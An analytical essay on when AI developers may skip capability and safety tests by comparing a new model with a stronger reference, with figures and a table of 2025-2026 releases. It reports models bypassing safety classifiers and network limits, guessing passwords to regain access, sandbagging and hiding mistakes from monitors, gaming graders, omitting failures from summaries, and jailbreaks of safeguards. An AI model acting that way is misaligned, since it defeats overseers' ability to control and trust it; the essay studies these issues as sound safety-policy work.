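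The contrast with the reference model, Mythos Preview, is even larger. Without safeguards, none of the coding attacks against it succeeded, even within 200 attempts. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview as the upper limit for what Opus 4.8 could do, but that did not make it an upper limit for what could go wrong.

Honesty, by contrast, improved. Anthropic gave models records of coding sessions that had partly failed and asked them to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. (Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, though the two figures imply more than sevenfold.) Opus 4.8 was also the first Claude model that never reported numbers from data it could see were flawed. Anthropic warns that these short, simple exercises are less informative about the long sessions in which such failures are most common.

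One known reason for the change is that Anthropic dropped Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents after finding that it had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Without this training, Opus 4.8 no longer behaved badly in a simulation of running a vending business, but it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals.

In OpenAI's sandbagging experiment, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on the test of dangerous knowledge, but Astra was far better at hiding deliberate mistakes from a monitor. If OpenAI had judged Sol safe because a monitor would notice misbehaviour, the tie would not have justified judging Astra safe too. Anthropic reported a similar problem with Mythos 5.1, which was among the company's best models at controlling what their written reasoning reveals.

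### Do the other checks cover the gap?

A developer can fairly reply that a capability comparison is meant to settle only capability, and that other checks, run on every release, cover behaviour and safeguards. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic skipped the biology tests that need human participants, but it ran about 2,600 automated investigations of the model's behaviour and had specialists spend more than a hundred hours on the alignment assessment. It also tested harmful requests in seven languages and gave an early version to the UK AI Security Institute. The public knows about the decline in resistance to prompt injection only because Anthropic looked for it and published the figures.

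The defence holds if the developer runs those checks afresh, on the version and in the settings it will sell. It fails if the developer also settles them by comparison. If Mythos Preview cannot do something, a weaker model probably cannot either, but the weaker model may still behave worse. No model in this group would be a safe upper limit for the others' behaviour. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Mythos Preview in its summaries, and when the UK Institute started it off on an attempt to sabotage safety research, it carried on 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.8 was far easier to hijack, and it refused only 81.7% of harmful tasks on a computer, compared with 93.8% for Mythos Preview.

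The checks must also be able to change the outcome. Anthropic has numerical thresholds for some of its biology tests, but it published no threshold for prompt injection that would have delayed Opus 4.8. Without one, a developer can measure a decline, explain it and release the model anyway, as Anthropic did. The explanation may be right, but it is easier to accept once the model is finished.

Tests of behaviour are also weaker evidence than tests of ability, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Opus 4.8 could tell real usage records from the UK Institute's imitations 79% of the time. Anthropic partly addressed this by building some of its tests from real work sessions, which were much harder for the model to identify as tests. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model also reasoned about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the task. Anthropic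 found no sign that this had made the finished model behave worse. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic asked to review the assessment, pointed out that no test looked specifically for a model gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

A developer that skips expert red-teaming can miss more than information about a model's ability. Specialists who spend days with a model also notice bad habits, such as presenting guesses as measured figures, and may find ways around its safeguards. A score below the reference model's can replace their rating of how much the model knows, but the developer still needs another way to learn about its habits and safeguards, such as a shorter session with fewer experts.

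A capability comparison therefore cannot replace tests of the new model's tendencies, test attacks on the finished product with its safeguards on, or an analysis of who will use it and what they will let it do. Some of this work is needed even when the model stays the same. In June, Anthropic announced plans to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. The weights and benchmark scores would not change, so the safety question would be entirely about the researchers, their accounts and the remaining safeguards.

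## When a comparison justifies leaving tests out

A comparison always leaves some doubt about how capable the new model is. This doubt matters less the further the reference model was below the capability threshold. If experts found that model far below the threshold, the new one could be somewhat more capable than its scores suggest and still not reach it. If they found it only just below, a small error in the comparison could lead testers to miss that the new model has crossed the threshold.

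### Distance from the threshold

For new models that improve on the reference, the Frontier Model Forum similarly advises that the need for deeper tests depends on how close the model might be to a threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real-world ability. A developer may accept a modest gain without deeper tests if the model is far from the threshold, because it would still be far away even if the measurement error were large. Close to the threshold, a small gain in score could reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability.

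Suppose a test of dangerous ability runs from 0 to 100 and the danger begins at 70. The new model scores no higher than the reference model. The developer allows 12 points for random error, close to the 11.6-point limit for two models that each score 50% on 100 questions, and 5 points for imperfect elicitation. The new model's ability is then at most

reference score + 12 + 5.

The comparison is enough only if the reference scored below 53. A reference score of 50 gives an upper bound of 67, which is low enough, but a score of 60 gives a bound of 77, so the developer needs more evidence. If the rule also allowed the new model to score 3 points higher, the reference would have to score below 50.

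Adding questions can make some comparisons precise enough to justify leaving tests out. Sixteen times as many would cut the random error from 12 points to 3, and the bound for a reference at 60 would fall to 68. More questions would not reduce the elicitation error, which always makes a model look weaker than it is. The developer should therefore add the two allowances in full instead of combining them as if both errors were random.

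A five-point allowance may also be far too small. GPT-5.4 gained 19 points on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks when it had five attempts instead of one. With a 19-point allowance, even a reference score of 50 gives an upper bound of 81. The allowance should grow over time, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after a release. The Forum suggests leaving room for these improvements or treating test results as valid only for a limited period.

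The biggest assumption is that someone can place the threshold on the scale. A developer that knew the danger began at 70 could compare the new model's score with that number and would not need a reference model. The reference model is useful because nobody knows where the threshold is, but experts have examined that model and judged it to be below the threshold. In practice, any estimate of how far below has to come from the experts' evidence.

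The evidence on Mythos Preview was fairly reassuring, since none of Anthropic's specialists gave it the top rating that would point to CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic was much less sure about Mythos 5 two months later, so it could accept more error in a comparison with Mythos Preview than in one with Mythos 5. In September, Opus 5.5 was also far from the threshold for automated AI research, scoring about 29 points below what Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its researchers. Anthropic could therefore apply the same verdict to Sonnet 5.5 even if it had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

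The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, has summarised what eight developers reported about their testing of 2025 models. According to the summary, Google builds a margin into its tests by setting an alert threshold, which gives early warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In hacking, it crossed the alert threshold for one capability level but did not reach the level itself.

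On this evidence, a developer could reasonably apply the earlier model's weapons verdict, but not its hacking verdict, to a weaker model, such as one from Google's cheaper Flash line. Google DeepMind's practice for testing later versions depends only on how much they have improved, not on how close the earlier model came to the threshold.

Some dangers do not show up in general capability scores. The Forum recommends thorough testing of a model that gains a new way to help with laboratory work, even if its general scores are below the frontier. It also warns that an attacker could combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, when neither would be enough alone. A new model that is weaker overall could still provide the ability that an existing model lacks.

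### When the developer already assumes the model is dangerous

A developer can also justify less testing by treating the model as dangerous from the start and applying the matching safeguards. Further tests could then only show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that a precise answer on whether the model is dangerous matters less when the safeguards are already in place. OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking in biology and hacking. It made no such assumption about AI self-improvement, so it needed test results to conclude that the model had no plausible chance of reaching OpenAI's High threshold.

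Having safeguards in place justifies leaving tests out only if those safeguards would also be adequate for the next threshold, or if the model is clearly below it. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the safeguards for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, so testing whether the model had reached CB-1 would not have changed its safeguards. Whether it had reached the next threshold, CB-2, still mattered. Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, has broader safeguards that also restrict legitimate biology research that could be put to dangerous uses. Anthropic ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 and gave it only the narrower protections of Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on most of the automated biology tests. Using the broader safeguards would have made the ranking much less important, but it would also have blocked some useful research.

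Anthropic was more cautious about hacking. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and 2 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same hacking safeguards as Fable 5, so the exact difference in ability between the two models mattered less. Unlike Fable 5, Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps people secure their own software. That exception may be worthwhile, but a developer that relies on matching safeguards has to justify each difference.

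The developer also has to test the safeguards on the model it is releasing. According to Anthropic, several outside testers of Fable 5's hacking safeguards mostly attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar ones. One of them, Trajectory Labs, found a way to use the protected model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, though it needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the safeguards. The same breach would be more serious with a stronger model. Anthropic gave the final version to another partner, which tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no help with any harmful single-message request about hacking.

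Even working safeguards leave some risk, which grows with the model's ability. If they stop 99% of misuse attempts, the remaining 1% do more damage with a better model. Developers who assume that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore reasonably skip the test for that threshold, but they still have reason to measure how far beyond it the model is.

### Eleven releases from 2025 and 2026

The table shows how developers have handled these decisions. The entries for Gemini and Grok come from the Future of Life Institute, and the rest come from the developers' own reports and announcements. "None named" means only that the developer's published account lists no omitted test.

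| Release | Reference model | What the developer ran | What it left out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini (April 2025) | None; judged together with the larger o3 | Tests of biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement | None named | None |
| OpenAI o3-pro (June 2025) | o3 | No separately published safety tests | A separate safety report | Same underlying model |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | None; judged against Google's thresholds | Benchmarks, questions from experts, hacking challenges, five AI-research tasks | Two AI-research tasks | Security concerns about internet access |
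| xAI Grok 4 (2025) | None | Benchmarks for biology, chemistry and hacking | The image questions in a virology test | None listed |
| Anthropic Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Mythos Preview | Tests of biology, hacking and behaviour | None named | Weaker overall than Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Mythos Preview | Automated biology tests, tests of hacking and behaviour | Expert red-teaming, uplift trials | No more capable than Mythos Preview |
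| Anthropic Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5, for AI research | Automated tests of AI research, among others | None named | Below Mythos 5 on every automated AI-research test |
| Anthropic Opus 5 (July 2026) | Mythos 5 | Automated biology tests, a small protein-design experiment, tests of hacking and behaviour | Expert red-teaming, uplift trials | Does not extend the frontier beyond Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Mythos 5.1 | Automated tests, expert red-teaming, outside testing by METR | None named | None |
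| Anthropic Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 | Automated biology tests, tests of hidden sabotage and behaviour | None named | Less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
| Anthropic Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Opus 5 and stronger models | Automated biology tests, tests of hidden sabotage and behaviour | Biology tests with experts and participants | Not at the frontier |

Anthropic uses the comparison most openly, partly because it has usually had a stronger model to compare with. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, a small update, was brief but still covered safeguards, behaviour and the company's scaling policy. Other developers have given outsiders less to examine. By the Institute's account, Meta reported testing whether Llama 4 could help with weapons but disclosed no methods, and DeepSeek did not mention such tests for R1. A published comparison that names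 its reference model and lists the omitted tests is better than either approach.

The comparison of Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview was the easiest of these to accept. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, and described it as less broadly capable and as the first model with the new hacking safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 fully succeeded in 1.2% of attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview. On a test of hidden sabotage, Opus 4.7 succeeded 1.5% to 2% of the time and Mythos Preview about 4%. Mowshowitz accepts the inference that if Mythos Preview does not reach the thresholds, Opus 4.7 should not either.

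Yet the choice of reference could have changed the answer. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to determine whether a model was significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, which did not cover Mythos Preview. The strongest model in that report was Opus 4.6, and Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 significantly more capable. Opus 4.7 therefore needed a new published risk discussion, even though the comparison with Mythos Preview let Anthropic carry over that model's favourable verdict. Both comparisons were correct, and Anthropic disclosed both, so readers could see that the verdict depended on a week-old model that few people could use.

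Opus 5 was a harder case because it scored about as well as a reference model that was near CB-2. Anthropic reduced the elicitation problem by testing several versions from different stages of training, including one without safety training, and reporting the highest score on each biology test. This approach is cautious because it makes the new model look as strong as possible. But because the scores were so high, the ranking depended on other evidence.

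### Has later testing contradicted a comparison?

There seems to be no published case of a developer clearing a model by comparison and later finding, in a full assessment, that it had crossed a threshold. This is weak reassurance, because developers seldom run the skipped tests on older models later. Anthropic had experts examine Opus 5.5 in September, but that was a new model, so their findings could not show whether the July ranking of Opus 5 was right.

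The clearest reversal concerned misalignment. On 24 July, Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Opus 5, partly because the model was no more capable than Fable 5 and had no worse tendencies. Within weeks, after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, it had raised its estimate for its models to low. This weakened the rating that Opus 5 had partly inherited from Fable 5, although the change did not come from retesting Opus 5 and doesn't show that it was worse than Fable 5.

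Some warning had come in July, when Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In another case, an earlier version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not regard these actions as a significant risk because the model was trying to finish its task and had no separate goal. A comparison with Fable 5 could not show how much these actions mattered, whether or not they were among the incidents behind the August change.

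The evidence that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in biology has remained mixed. Anthropic had relied on the small experiment in which Mythos 5 completed a protein-design project and Opus 5 did not. The longer version of the RNA test gave this some support, since Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on three of four measures when given 24 hours and reports from eight earlier attempts. But on a separate protein-design benchmark, for which Anthropic published figures in September, Opus 5 scored higher at creating proteins (42.4% to 40.4%) and about the same at choosing which designs to test first (48.0% to 48.2%). The benchmark's problems are short and well defined, so these results do not refute Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 struggles with long projects, but that claim rests on a few long runs.

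Anthropic's rankings are also not entirely consistent. In its summary for Sonnet 5.5, it rated the model's ability to help create new weapons at or below that of Opus 5, and so gave it Opus 5's narrower safeguards. In its summary for Haiku 5.5, it ranked that model *below* Opus 5 but *well below* Sonnet 5.5, which implies that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. The wording may be loose, but if the later ranking is right, the reason for giving Sonnet 5.5 the narrower safeguards was wrong.

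### Saving experts for the strongest models

The best argument for leaving tests out is that expert time is scarce and a verdict on the strongest model can also apply to weaker ones. Suppose a developer has 30 days of expert time for five releases. It could spend 6 days on each model or all 30 on the strongest. If the other four really are weaker, a thorough verdict on the strongest covers them too, whereas 6 days on the weakest would not show what the strongest can do.

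Anthropic has mostly followed this pattern. It had experts test Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, it had them test Opus 5.5 too, although the two models did about equally well on its biology and chemistry evaluations. The red-teamers found that Opus 5.5 still struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after reading only their abstracts, and made errors that a non-expert would miss. These findings support a verdict much better than similar scores on automated tests do.

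Developers also keep the tests that take less work to run. Anthropic measured whether Haiku 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task without being caught, even though the model was far less capable than frontier models. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, it succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. If human testing would only confirm a gap this large, the experts' time is better spent on other work.

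### The developer's interest in the result

The main objection is that the developer chooses the reference model and the tests, explains any unfavorable scores, and benefits from a faster and cheaper release. Anthropic left out the human biology tests for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5. Each model had beaten its reference on at least part of an automated biology test, and each time Anthropic had an explanation. For example, Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at one part of predicting RNA properties, but Anthropic pointed out that the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

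Each explanation may be right, but when an unexpected result never leads to more testing, it is hard to know what result would. The Forum notes that developers may prefer to test too many models because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. However, a company close to a launch has an incentive to test too few.

This objection is strongest when the reference model is near the threshold. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview, a biased judge would have had to overlook a very large gap to reach the wrong answer. For Opus 5, judging a few experiments slightly differently could have changed the ranking.

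### Retesting after a surprise

A developer does not have to choose between a full assessment and no human testing. It can decide in advance which results would trigger a smaller retest. Useful triggers include:

- the new model beats the reference on a relevant test by more than the error allowance;
- the new model gains a kind of ability that the benchmarks do not cover;
- people who use the model find it more capable than its scores suggest;
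- a set amount of time or improvement has built up since the last full assessment.

The Forum reports that many developers already run fuller tests once a model has improved by a set amount or a set time has passed, however far the model seems to be from the threshold. Anthropic also watches how its own staff use a model. It argued that a big practical advance in Opus 5's ability to do AI research would have led to more use inside the company, and its internal figures showed no jump in use. This is a good check for research ability, but it would not work for weapons, because the staff's ordinary work would not reveal whether a model could help build them.

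A retest should address the specific result that was surprising. For Haiku 5.5, two or three specialists could have spent a day checking whether its better RNA predictions helped with any realistic task. For Opus 5, Anthropic could have run the protein-design project eight times with each model, which would have given a much more reliable ranking than three runs. At $10,000 per project, the sixteen runs would have cost up to $160,000 plus computing time, a modest amount for a company of its size.

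Some triggers will be false alarms. If a developer runs five independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a new model that is equal to the tested one, about 23% of such models will trigger a retest (1 − 0.95⁵). This is tolerable if the retest takes days, but a developer that had to run a full uplift trial each time would soon look for reasons to ignore the trigger.

Triggers also miss models whose scores look ordinary. To catch some of these, a developer could run the full tests on a random sample of the skipped models. These checks would measure how often comparisons give the wrong answer, which cannot be determined from published results. Convincing evidence would take time to build up, because ten checks without a failure would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. Even a few checks would weaken the developer's incentive to explain away surprising results,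 because it could not predict which explanations experts would later test.

### Who should decide

At present, the developer decides whether a comparison justifies leaving tests out, even under the European Code. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results for o3 and o4-mini and concluded that neither model reached the High capability threshold. An internal group independent of the product team is better than none, but it shares the company's interest in the release.

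An outside reviewer could examine the decision to skip tests without repeating them. The reviewer would need the reference model's full assessment, the list of tests fixed beforehand, every score for both models, and the developer's explanation of anything unexpected. Reading these might take a few days, compared with weeks for an expert exercise. The reviewer should be able to order a partial retest, because advice the company can ignore will have little effect close to a release date.

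Anthropic has tried a lighter form of review in which an AI model reads the company's internal discussions and judges whether the published account of a model's behaviour is fair. Mythos Preview did this for Opus 4.7 and found the account fair, if mild in places. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic asked only whether the summary matched its internal findings, not whether those findings were right. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested giving the reviewing model deliberately unreasonable summaries to see whether it noticed. The same check would suit human reviewers. A reviewer who approves a comparison with a planted error, such as a missing test on which the new model did better, adds little protection.

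Outside review takes time too, so the need for it should depend on the distance from the threshold. If experts found the reference model far below the threshold and the new model shows no surprises, the developer can reasonably decide alone and publish its reasons. If the reference model was near the threshold, or the new model beat it on a relevant test, someone who does not gain from the release should decide. By that standard, Anthropic could have decided for itself about Opus 4.7's weapons risk but needed an outside reviewer for Opus 5.
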